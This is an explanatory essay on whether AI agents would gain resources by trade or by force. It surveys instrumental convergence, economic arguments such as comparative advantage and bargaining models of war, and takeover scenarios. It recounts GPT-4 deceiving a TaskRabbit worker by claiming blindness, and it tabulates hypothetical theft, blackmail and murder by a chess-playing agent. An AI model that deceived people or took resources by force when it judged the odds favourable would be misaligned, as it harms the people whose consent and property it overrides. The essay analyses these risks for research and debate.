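# Whether AI agents would acquire resources by trade or by force

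## What it means for an AI agent to acquire resources, and the ways open to it

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal, such as booking a trip, running a web shop or looking for a new drug. Most such tasks use scarce resources. Every agent needs compute, meaning processing hardware and the time to run on it, and many tasks also require goods, money or people's work. Nearly all of these resources already belong to someone.

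An agent can get a resource by trading for it, which means giving the owner something they accept in return, or by taking it without the owner's informed consent, through theft, fraud, threats or violence. People who study the risks of AI disagree about which a capable agent would choose. Their disagreement is based on an older one about why an agent would want resources at all.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

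In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is the drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. He said that having more of them helps with almost any goal, and that a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

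Omohundro's standard example, described in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It needs compute to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It could also get compute by breaking into computers and money by robbing banks, and its utility function (the formula by which it scores outcomes) includes nothing except chess. Omohundro concluded that this harmless-looking goal gives the robot a reason to do both. The robot also has a reason to hurry, since resources it acquires early serve it for longer and become unavailable to others.

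*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the argument a mathematical form. In simplified notation, let F(R) be the set of plans that an agent can carry out with resources R, and let V(R) be the score of the best plan in that set. If the agent's resources grow to R′, which contains all of R, every old plan is still available, because the agent can leave the surplus unused. F(R′) therefore contains F(R), and V(R′) ≥ V(R). The extra resources have positive value whenever every best plan in F(R′) needs them. This holds for any goal, but it leaves out what the agent must give up or risk to get from R to R′, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about trade and force.

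Philosophers now call this idea the instrumental convergence thesis, a name from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that a few such goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The goals he discussed were preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked calling them "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. Nobody would say, for example, that people have a drive to file tax returns, which they file to avoid trouble.

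Bostrom expected even modest goals to lead an agent to acquire resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check the count again and again, as long as it had no better use for those resources. But he thought the effort may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources easily, or for one that competes with agents of similar power. He also said explicitly that the thesis predicts which intermediate goals an agent would pursue, but not the actions it would take to pursue them. The thesis therefore leaves open whether the chess robot would buy its books or steal them.

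In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that resources would help many agents from the claim that many agents will pursue them, and both from the much stronger claim that agents will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot does not rebut this, because Omohundro stipulated that it has a single goal, and Thorstad thinks real agents do not closely resemble it. He reports that when he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused on moral grounds. An answer to a hypothetical question in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do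 with real tools, but it does show that a system can consider more than the literal goal.

Other philosophers have asked what can be predicted about an agent if its goals are unknown and treated as drawn at random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. According to Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Gallow does not count power among the things that agents would generally seek. Tarsney argues that the convergence thesis contains some truth but often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's final goals, one frequently cannot say which of its options gives it more power. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The thesis alone is therefore of little help in predicting whether an ordinary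 agent would buy a resource or steal it.

### From exchange to violence

Omohundro wrote that if others hold resources, systems will be motivated to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He did not say which of these an agent would prefer. The list runs roughly from least to most harmful to the owner, and the chess robot can illustrate each step.

| Way of getting it | Compute | Goods | Labour |
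|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Rents server time at the listed price | Buys chess books | Pays a tutor the agreed fee |
| Manipulation | Gets free server time by posing as a school | Talks a collector into a donation to a charity that does not exist | Hires a tutor under a false name and for a false purpose |
| Theft | Breaks into a company's machines and runs on them | Diverts a shipment of books | Has the lessons and never pays |
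| Domination | Threatens to publish a firm's secrets unless it hands over servers | Makes a bookshop deliver under the same threat | Blackmails a tutor into teaching |
| Murder | Kills the guards of a data centre and occupies it | Kills a collector for his library | Nothing to gain: a dead tutor gives no lessons |

Only the top row is exchange. Manipulation is harder to classify because the owner does agree, but is misled about what they are agreeing to. During early safety tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, the testers had it hire a person through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that when the worker asked why it needed help, the model pretended to be blind. Although this looked like an ordinary hire, the worker's consent was not informed, so by the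 definition above the model took the labour.

Labour differs from the other two columns because a tutor has to be alive, present and at least minimally cooperative, whereas servers and books work equally well for whoever holds them. An agent that needs people's work therefore has a reason to stop short of the bottom row.

The scale also doesn't measure the effort, expense or risk of each step. A break-in may take less effort than an elaborate lie, and renting a server may be easier than either. An agent that cares only about chess has no reason to try the rows in order from the top. It would pick whichever row offers the best return for the effort, expense and risk involved.

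### Whose goal the agent serves

People often confuse two questions: what an agent does when it works for an owner who profits from the result, and what it does for a goal of its own that its makers or users did not intend. Researchers call an agent with such a goal misaligned.

An agent that buys server time on its owner's account is a purchasing tool, and the owner usually bears the blame as well as the expense. Such purchases show what businesses find convenient, but they are little evidence of what a misaligned agent would do. A misaligned agent starts from a worse position because, as the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein point out, the company that owns an AI system also owns all of its time and all the funds it generates under present law. The agent therefore has no time of its own in which to earn money. To pay for something for its own purposes, it must first keep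 back earnings that legally belong to someone else, which is already a form of taking.

An agent might take resources to pursue its owner's goals, or buy them to pursue its own. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a highly capable system instructed to cure cancer, which might try to kidnap human test subjects, though its owner would be horrified by the method. A misaligned agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might pay its electricity bills for years because paying is the easiest way to keep calculating, so its good behaviour would reflect its circumstances as much as the agent itself. Bostrom warns that if such an agent came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it, its conduct would change at once.

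### How strong the agent is

An agent's potential gain from taking resources depends on its strength relative to the people it would take them from. Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels of power.

Low-power systems are ones people can reliably control, no matter how sharply the systems' interests conflict with theirs. GPT-4 is an example, since its operators could turn it off instantly. The paper puts the language models of early 2026 in this group too, although it also reports that the AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes.

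Moderate-power systems have roughly human abilities, give or take a wide margin. Such a system might escape human control and pursue its goal undisturbed, but an all-out conflict could also end badly for it. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity, and they might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein add that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every task, would not necessarily be a high-power system, because it might still find people worth trading with.

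Whether an agent would buy or take may well depend on how powerful it is. With a low-power agent, the decision lies largely with the people in charge, who can stop it when it steals and correct it. A moderate-power agent has a real choice between the two, which is why Salib and Goldstein direct their proposals at such agents. A high-power agent would lose almost nothing by taking, so trade would survive only if people had something the agent could not seize, or if it valued their consent for its own sake.

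The levels measure an agent against humanity as a whole, but most thefts require far less power than matching humanity would. An agent that its makers could shut down may still empty a badly guarded account, so humans could keep overall control of AI agents that commit many small thefts.

### Opportunity cost and money

The cost of a theft includes its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the time and other resources it takes. Suppose an agent can earn $40 an hour by writing software and wants a block of server time that rents for $300. If breaking into a server takes ten hours, the theft costs $400 in lost earnings, so the agent would do better to work and pay the rent, even if nobody would ever catch it. If the break-in takes five hours, it costs $200, which is $100 cheaper than renting. Greater skill can make theft more or less attractive, because a more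 skilled agent breaks in faster but can also earn more per hour from honest work.

Salib and Goldstein expect owners to shut down misaligned systems because of opportunity cost, since every hour such a system spends on its own goal is an hour of work the company loses. Opportunity cost also underlies comparative advantage, which means that an agent may gain by paying people for tasks it could do better itself, because its own time has more valuable uses.

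Exchange also requires finding a partner. Salib and Goldstein imagine people giving AI systems computing power in return for the cure for a deadly cancer. As barter, this works only if whoever has the computers also wants the cure. Economists call this requirement the double coincidence of wants, and it rules out most of the deals that people would otherwise make. For example, the chess robot can offer analysis of old games in return for lessons, but the tutor already has plenty of analysis and wants to pay her rent.

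Money removes the difficulty by serving as a medium of exchange, which people accept in payment because they expect others to accept it from them. The robot can sell its analysis to whoever wants it and pay the tutor, who can pay her landlord, even if the tutor has no use for the analysis and the landlord has no use for lessons. An agent with one saleable skill can therefore buy anything on the market it can afford, provided that it can hold and spend money in some form, perhaps a cryptocurrency.

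An agent with nothing to sell has a harder time acquiring resources by trade. Omohundro suggested that a system that has become very poor might accept payment for changing its own goals to promote a marketer's products.

Money makes honest trade far easier because it can be exchanged for many kinds of resources, but this also makes it worth stealing. Stolen chess books are useful mainly to chess players, while stolen money can buy compute, books or tutors. A thief who wants several resources can therefore steal money instead of stealing each one separately.

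### Four views

Some writers, including Hall and Waser, hold that an agent usually does better by trade than by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite them for the claim that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation benefits those systems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves, like Bostrom, expect an agent to cooperate only while cooperation serves its goal better than taking, so a much stronger agent would take what it wanted. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law decides which option serves an agent better, because an agent that can own property and enforce contracts has something to lose by violence. Another view is that people could lose control even to agents that bought everything they acquired, because those agents could come to own so much that people no longer had a say.

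## The view that trade is usually cheaper than force

Several writers, many of them economists, conclude that even an agent with no concern for people would usually buy what it needs rather than take it. They reason that theft and violence use up effort, invite punishment and often damage the thing the agent wants. An agent that can own property and sell its work can avoid these problems by earning money and trading.

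Some of the reasons for this view apply only to an agent that people could catch or defeat. Others apply even to an agent certain to win a fight, and these matter more because people worry most about such agents.

### The risk of getting caught

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, predicts that agents with goals of their own will appear well before any of them could take over the world. His example is an agent of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals or cheats, people may catch it and switch it off, and it gets no paperclips while off. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can work for pay and buy or make paperclips openly. Barnett thinks it would get more paperclips that way.

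An agent that can earn money honestly has more to lose by stealing. Suppose an agent expects to earn $500,000 over its working life and considers stealing $20,000, with a 10% chance that people will catch it and shut it down for good. Its expected loss is $50,000, which is more than it would gain from the theft. An agent that cannot keep its earnings has no such income to lose, so the same theft looks attractive. Barnett therefore wants AI agents to have legal rights. Salib does too, and in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025) he argued for letting them make contracts, hold property and sue.

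In the comments on Barnett's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the same reasoning can also favor force. An agent that can own property gets more paperclips than one that can't, but an agent that owns property and also secretly releases a pandemic might get more still. He imagined an agent whose human business partners are managing their side of a contract badly. Its expected wealth would double if they fell ill and died, but it would have a 40% chance of getting caught if it caused their deaths. Byrnes thinks such an agent could rationally take the gamble.

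Byrnes also doubts that human honesty is a good guide to how AI agents would behave. He thinks nearly everyone wants to act in ways that people they respect would approve of, so most of us never look for safe ways to steal. A society can cope with the 1% or so who lack that motive, but the same laws might not work if almost everyone lacked it, including the police and the judges.

Barnett replied that people avoid fraud mainly because it tends to fail. Where cheating works, it spreads, as it has among students who use ChatGPT for schoolwork, and societies then usually change the rules so that it no longer works. If he is right, honesty depends on enforcement, and an agent that was much better than people at hiding what it did would probably steal more than they do, because the fear of punishment deters an agent only to the extent that others can detect its actions.

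According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the classic arguments for expecting catastrophe also rely heavily on AI systems being able to take over the world very easily, by many different routes. Without that assumption, an agent deciding whether to try faces much more complicated trade-offs.

### Buying from people who are worse at everything

Comparative advantage gives even an agent that outperforms people at every task a reason to buy from them. Suppose that an AI and a person can each spend an hour on research or on making machine parts:

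| | Research in an hour | Parts in an hour | Research given up to make one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 units | 50 | 2 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 5 | 0.2 units |

The AI is a hundred times better than the person at research and ten times better at making parts. But the AI gives up 2 units of research for each part it makes, while the person gives up only 0.2. Both are better off if the AI gives the person between 0.2 and 2 units of research for each part.

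Suppose each part trades for 1 unit of research. The person spends an hour making five parts and trades them to the AI for 5 units. They could have produced only 1 unit of research in that hour, so they gain 4. The AI would have needed six minutes to make the five parts. It can use that time to produce 10 units of research instead, give 5 to the person, and keep the other 5.

The size of the gap in ability doesn't change this result. If the AI became a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would still give up 2 units of research for each part it made, and buying five parts would still save it 5 units. But it could produce those 5 units in under a fifth of a second, instead of three minutes. Finding the seller and checking the parts could easily take longer than that.

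The example also compares trade only with self-sufficiency. If the AI could take the five parts without losing anything, it would save 10 units of research instead of 5. Trade beats theft here only if the AI would lose more by stealing the parts than by buying them, which takes three minutes of its original working time. Comparative advantage alone therefore can't show that an agent would choose trade over force.

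*AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* applies the idea to a superintelligence that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Maintaining its chips and power stations would take computing power away from the search, so it would leave the maintenance to people and, in exchange, cure diseases and grow crops for them. One reader replied that this assumes the AI has a fixed size. Two people on an island with enough food for two have good reason to cooperate. But if one of them could split into two copies, each more productive than the other person, it would have a reason to kill that person and feed the second copy instead.

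The post's author replied that the creature would probably not attack unless it was confident of winning without serious injury. That may be true, but the argument then relies on the risk of losing, and comparative advantage was supposed to work without it. The sums in the table hold however strong the AI is, but the conclusion that it would leave people alone also requires either that fighting is risky or that the AI can't turn their food, land and energy into more working hours of its own.

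### What force cannot seize

The AI researcher Katja Grace doesn't think ants' weakness is the reason people don't trade with them. People who expect a superintelligence to ignore human property often compare humans to ants, and say nobody trades with ants because they are too weak to make anyone pay.

Ants could help people by cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, digging tunnels, chasing away other insects, or staying out of kitchens. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if the ants accepted sugar. For perhaps $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. People can get almost none of this help by force, since they can only kill the ants and take some dirt and a few crumbs.

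Grace thinks people cannot make the deal with ants because nobody can tell the ants what to do or make them understand that they would get something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain they made five minutes earlier. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this communication obstacle. Even a person with no useful skills could offer to move out of the way, and accepting that offer might take an AI fewer resources than removing them.

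Dogs and horses are a harder case for Grace. People can instruct and reward these animals, but they own and breed them instead of bargaining with them. Grace also accepts that ants can do things people can't, while AI systems will probably one day be able to do everything people do. Her argument shows that weakness alone doesn't rule out trade, and that violence is a poor way to get skilled work. Both points apply even if the weaker side would lose a fight, but only if it has something worth buying.

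The same condition limits an argument by the economist Garett Jones. *AGI and War* recounts his point that the powerful mostly trade with the powerless instead of destroying them, even though enormous differences in power already exist. The post replies that people are currently the most valuable part of the economy, ahead of natural resources and of machines and buildings. A conqueror who kills the population therefore destroys most of what there is to gain. That would be true even for an AI that was certain to win, but only while people produce most of what it wants, because land, metal and sunlight would be just as useful to it without their owners.

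Some machinery would probably not survive a fight, because the losing side could wreck it. An AI that wants working data centres therefore has reason to fear sabotage even if it expects to win. How much this matters depends on how well it can guard the data centres.

### Why AI agents might protect human property

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) considered the laws that many AI agents would share with people, whereas the arguments so far concern one agent and the people it might rob. He compared choosing future robots, by which he meant AI systems of every kind, to choosing a country to live in. Someone who has to emigrate looks for a place where their skills are in demand, goods are cheap and theft is rare, and pays little attention to surveys of the inhabitants' values.

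Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be as capable and law-abiding as possible, because such robots make the best trading partners. Once robots are far more capable, people would be like pensioners abroad, with few skills to sell but an income from what they own. He thought this "retirement income" could buy a comfortable life if the robots used the same law with people as with each other.

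The philosopher David Chalmers expected disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replied that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who differ greatly. These methods require each side to predict the other's behaviour and translate what it says, but they don't require shared goals.

Hanson saw other dangers. Rich AI systems might outbid people for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. Demand for human workers could also fall, as demand for horses did when cars made most of them worth less than their keep. But people, unlike horses, can own property, and Hanson thought that modest savings could support many descendants if property rights stayed secure. He also admitted that war and theft still happen. To reduce the risk, he recommended that people and AI systems live among each other and settle all their disputes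 through the same institutions, so that alliances of shared interest would include both.

Guive Assadi, interviewed by Daniel Filan (2026) in *48*, another episode of AXRP, has developed this into an argument that does not depend on demand for human labour. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Barnett also works there, so both have a commercial interest in AI progress.

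Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where he estimates that all property is worth around a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states have enough votes to amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves, and they would win any war over it. He argues that they don't do this because the people of every other state would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose their property also have less reason to work or invest, so there would be less for anyone to buy. In an economy with many AI systems of differing ability, the weakest ones would also fear being next if the others robbed people.

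Filan objected that the stronger systems could take everything from people, who by then would produce nothing, and spare any AI that still did useful work. Assadi answered that newer models would eventually make those useful AI systems obsolete as well. They would then be living on their savings, like people, and would not want a rule that allowed others to rob the unproductive. Filan noted that this argument assumes AI progress continues. It also assumes that an AI cannot escape obsolescence through upgrades, though Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too.

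Assadi cites Russia after 1917 as evidence of what happens when owners lose everything. The Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. He says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd together lost nearly 60% of their population. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse. The comparison with AI is also loose, because the Bolsheviks attacked nearly every large owner at once. In other cases, a strong group has dispossessed a weaker one and kept property secure among its own members.

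Assadi's argument assumes a world with many AI systems, none of them safe from the rest, in which robbing people would make the other AIs fear for their own property. It doesn't require people to be able to defend themselves. It wouldn't apply to a single AI that dominated all the others, because that AI could rob people without putting its own property at risk.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans gave a reason why even a lone AI might choose not to seek more power. He considered an AI that wants only paperclips and could take far more resources if it first became more powerful. To gain that power, it would have to create other AI agents that specialise in doing so. But it could not be sure of controlling them, just as people cannot be sure of controlling it. They might use the resources for their own purposes, leaving fewer for paperclips,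 so the AI might choose not to create them.

Gans's reasoning would apply even if people had no way to resist. But an AI would not face the problem he describes if it could increase its own power without changing its goal, or make copies that reliably shared that goal.

### Whether a stronger side needs to bargain

In a discussion of the philosopher Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett responded to the objection, often made by critics, that a party strong enough to take everything has no need to negotiate. He wrote that economic models of war already assume that the parties have unrelated goals, and that the models' assumptions are "robust to differences in power". War wastes resources whoever wins, so rational parties who can communicate should usually prefer a settlement.

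*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* sets out political scientist James Fearon's model, on which this view is based. Two sides can divide a pot of resources by agreement, or they can fight for the whole pot and each lose some resources in the process. Suppose the pot is worth 100, fighting would use up resources worth 5 on each side, and the AI side has an 80% chance of winning. The AI side can expect 75 from a war, and people can expect 15. Any settlement that gives the AI side between 75 and 85 is better for both than war.

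If the AI side's chance of winning rises to 99%, it can expect 94 from a war, and people can expect to lose more than they gain. Both sides can still do better by settling than by fighting, as Barnett claims, but people can get at most 6 from a settlement. Greater strength leaves a reason to bargain but reduces what the weaker side can get, until that is little more than the losses the stronger side would suffer in defeating it.

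Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the two sides may disagree about the odds of victory. The AI side might put its chance at 99% while people put theirs at 50%. With the same costs, the AI side would then demand at least 94 and people at least 45, which is more than the whole pot. Barnett accepted that mistakes like this could lead to war and did not dispute a chance of war above 10%, but he denied that war was the default outcome.

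In his exchange with Byrnes, Barnett added that as people grow weaker, others have less reason to harm them, even though doing so becomes easier. Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. Many people would have a reason to if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's governments. This argument explains why an AI might not attack people to remove a rival, but it works less well if people own things the AI wants, as they would in the comfortable retirement Hanson describes.

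Barnett also considered whether AI systems might treat people as people treat wild animals, which often die when people clear a forest, though nobody meant to kill them. He thought they would not, because people can negotiate and keep agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up with AI. Like Assadi, he expected AI systems to protect the less capable, since the systems might one day be less capable than others themselves.

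Byrnes replied that a settlement both sides prefer to war may just be extortion. As the AI side stood to lose less by fighting, it could offer people less and less, until it offered only a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett conceded that extortion could happen, but he expected AI systems to create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed. In the example above, if the pot and the losses from fighting both grew a hundredfold, people's largest possible share would be worth 600, six times the original pot. Barnett acknowledged that he had not fully defended this hope. It also depends on the AI side keeping the agreement after it has become strong enough to break it with little loss.

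## The view that a much stronger agent would take what it wants

Other writers expect that an AI would break its agreements if it could do so with little harm to itself. They generally accept that trade can benefit both sides, but they worry about an agent that does not care what happens to people and that people could neither catch nor defeat.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. The book's chapter "We'd Lose" defends the premise that a superintelligence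 would win a fight with humanity, and has an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about that, the risk of losing a fight may be enough to keep an agent trading. If they are right, people need some other protection, and comparative advantage is often suggested.

### Trading with people or taking their resources

Stuart Armstrong, in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, tests that suggestion with an example measured in energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. As the theory of comparative advantage predicts, both gain if the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person spends 10,000 joules to get two hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI spends 10 joules to get a video instead of 20.

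But the AI saves only 10 joules by trading. If it seized the 10,000 joules that the person uses for one video, it could make 500 videos. Taking the energy is worth a thousand times as much to the AI as the trade. Armstrong concludes that the AI would hold back only if it had the right motives, or if it expected to lose more than it gained by taking the energy. He thinks it might try even with one chance in fifty thousand of success, though this is true only if it would lose almost nothing by failing and could still go on trading.

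Stealing a finished video would save Armstrong's AI 20 joules at most. The AI has a stronger incentive to seize the energy the person would have used to make the video, and this incentive grows with the AI's abilities. If the AI became ten times as efficient at both tasks, trading would still save it only enough energy to make half a video, while the seized energy would be enough to make 5,000.

The example leaves out another trade, in which the AI buys the energy. A person who can make only one hamburger from 10,000 joules should be glad to sell them for two hamburgers. The AI would spend 10 joules making the two hamburgers and have 9,990 left. Stealing the energy would save it only 10 joules, so even a slight risk or effort would make theft the worse choice.

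This reply is strongest when people sell cheaply. If several AIs bid against each other, the price might rise until 10,000 joules bought well over a thousand hamburgers. People would then enjoy a comfortable retirement like the one Hanson described, but each AI would also save far more by stealing. The reply also depends on people being willing to sell. They need some of their energy and land to stay alive and would not sell that part at any price, so an AI that wanted all of it could not get it by trade.

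In the economist David Ricardo's original example of comparative advantage, England needs 220 hours of work to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs 170. The two countries can produce more between them if each specialises, and each will agree to do so only if it ends up no worse off than it would be alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, by a blogger who writes as sherrinford, points out that this comparison makes sense only if each country is free to be left alone.

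Sherrinford then imagines an evil twin of Ricardo, whose example has the dictator of England conquer Portugal and force everyone there to work. The dictator should still assign cloth and wine according to comparative advantage, because that produces the most. But we can no longer infer from the theory whether the Portuguese benefit. In Ricardo's version they could refuse to trade and support themselves, but in this one they would die if they refused. Horses were in a similar position, since they never chose to trade with their owners and could not opt out.

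Comparative advantage could therefore give a superintelligence a reason to put people to work, but not a reason to pay them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) accepts that such an AI might enslave people, but he expects self-interest to limit its cruelty. A patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over time. This limit holds only while people produce something the AI wants and cannot get elsewhere with fewer resources.

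### Why strong firms and nations still trade

Some readers objected that Armstrong's reasoning is not specific to AI. A big company would also like a small competitor's factory for nothing, and a rich country could use its neighbour's land. Companies and countries still trade with each other all the time, although countries have also conquered one another.

In a note about nations added to his post, Armstrong wrote that one country is very rarely better than another at everything, let alone by such an extreme margin. Most of a country's value is in its infrastructure and its people, which an invader would need time and effort to rebuild or win over. The invader would suffer damage too. Countries also avoid risks and seldom plan far ahead, and an American government that wanted to invade Britain would find it very hard to persuade its own population.

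Some of these restraints would not apply to a superintelligence with a single goal. It would have no voters to persuade, and it could plan over thousands of years. But it would still suffer damage in a war, and it would have reason to spare people for as long as it needed their work. Armstrong's answer therefore depends on his assumption that the AI would be hundreds of times better at everything.

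Companies are a different case, because police and courts stop a supermarket from seizing the corner shop. The stronger company may still want the weaker one's resources more than its workers. For example, an oil company that finds oil under a farm will offer to buy the land, because the law makes it pay, but it won't ask the farmer to do the drilling.

Armstrong says much the same about AI. He writes that if people already have guarantees that protect them, comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with them, but comparative advantage does not itself protect them. Hanson and Assadi also rely on secure property, so the two camps are closer on this point than they seem. They disagree about whether any institution could restrain an agent far stronger than the people who set it up.

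### A wage too low to live on

An AI that never stole anything might still pay people too little to survive. In the earlier example, the five machine parts the AI bought from a person were worth at most 10 units of research to it, because it could make them itself in six minutes. The person needs food, warmth and shelter, but the AI could use the land and energy that provide them to run more computers. Suppose the inputs that sustain the person for the hour spent making the parts would yield the AI 20 units of research. The AI would pay up to 20 for those inputs but no more than 10 for the parts, so the person's earnings would not cover their upkeep.

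The gap in ability matters a great deal here, although it made no difference to whether the two could gain from trade. Suppose the AI becomes ten times as productive at both tasks with the same inputs. In 36 seconds, it could now make the five parts or produce 10 units of research. The parts are still worth at most 10 units to it, but the inputs that keep the person alive would now yield 200.

In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky described an AI that wants only paperclips and doesn't hate anyone. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, the AI could make paperclips from the atoms in a person's body, so leaving that person alive would mean making fewer paperclips. Caplan agreed that AI systems would not automatically be nice.

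In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky adds that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Like Hanson, he gives the example of horses that were no longer worth feeding. In Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), the economist Tyler Cowen had noted that owners sold many draught horses for slaughter as tractors and other engines replaced them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise warns that even if people always have something useful to do, this may not be enough for them to flourish.

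One reader of sherrinford's post pointed out that horses did not disappear. By this reader's figures, the United States had about 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million recently. The reader thought people kept horses because they enjoy riding. If so, the remaining horses survive more because people are fond of them than because of the market value of their work, and the AI in these arguments has no such fondness for people.

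Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that people are unlikely to share the horses' fate. Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, whereas he thinks AI systems and people will differ more in what they do well. People can also use new technology to become more productive, which horses could not do. And people own the AI systems and will spend some of the income from them on things that other people make.

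Tabarrok's last point assumes that people keep control of AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. His other points apply even to an independent agent, but they don't show how much it would pay. If AI made parts so plentiful that their price fell by 90%, a person who made five times as many would earn only half as much.

A shortage of computers might also protect wages. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that scarce compute will force AI systems to specialise, leaving other work to people. The economist Noah Smith expects that something, perhaps chip manufacturing, will always limit the supply of AI. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* accepts Smith's account of today's labour market but doubts that it extends to a world where AI is better at everything.

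The example above already assumes that compute is scarce. The AI buys the parts only because six minutes of its time are valuable, and that time is still worth less than the person's upkeep. Whether people could live on what the AI pays depends on whether it can turn farmland and electricity into more computing. If it lacks only chips, food may stay cheap and a low wage could be enough. If it can build more chips and needs land and power to run them, it will compete with people for what they need to survive.

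People might also learn to live on less. If better technology cut the inputs for an hour's upkeep to a tenth, the cost in the second version of the example would fall from 200 back to 20, still twice the highest possible wage. If it cut them to a hundredth, the cost would be 2 and the person could live comfortably. An AI able to improve its own computers could probably improve farming too, but the theory of comparative advantage doesn't determine which would improve faster.

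Low wages mainly threaten people who have to buy what they need. Someone who owns a productive field can eat from it however low wages fall. The danger for them is still losing the field, which could happen if they sell it or the AI takes it.

### Replacing people with better suppliers

Even if people can make something the AI wants, the AI may be able to get it with fewer resources than trade would require. Yudkowsky compares trade with a superintelligence to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault would buy it only if he would get more than $77 of enjoyment from it and could not buy one for less elsewhere.

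An AI could build a machine to make what it now gets from people by trade. Suppose the machine makes five parts an hour from inputs that would otherwise yield 2 units of research. The AI would then give a person at most 2 units for five parts, instead of 10. The person might still accept 1.5, because they could produce only 1 unit of research in the same hour. If the machine's inputs would otherwise yield less than 1 unit, even this trade would end.

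The machine also gives the AI a new use for the inputs that keep the person alive, so it faces the same choice as the self-copying creature on the island. Inputs worth 20 units of research would run ten of these machines, which would make 50 parts an hour instead of five.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement *Resources for Chapter 5* that "humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". A reader of sherrinford's post guessed that a superintelligence could get three times as much electricity from the same sunlight with better solar panels, and over ten times as many crops with indoor farms. The same reader compared hiring people to letting a toddler cook dinner with $77 of ingredients. Supervision, delays and mistakes can make even an unpaid helper a net loss.

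Another reader answered that this argument includes too little about what else the superintelligence could do with its time. If its time were valuable enough, even slow and clumsy help might be worth trading for. That reply is fair when only the AI itself could do the job, but weaker if the AI can build a simple machine to do it, since the machine's time has no better use.

Gans replies that an AI might not dare to create helpers it could not control. This objection is stronger when the replacements are intelligent than when they are simple machines. Thompson sets this objection aside and assumes an AI strong enough to control any agents it creates. Building replacements would also take time and resources, so an AI might trade with people for a while before replacing them.

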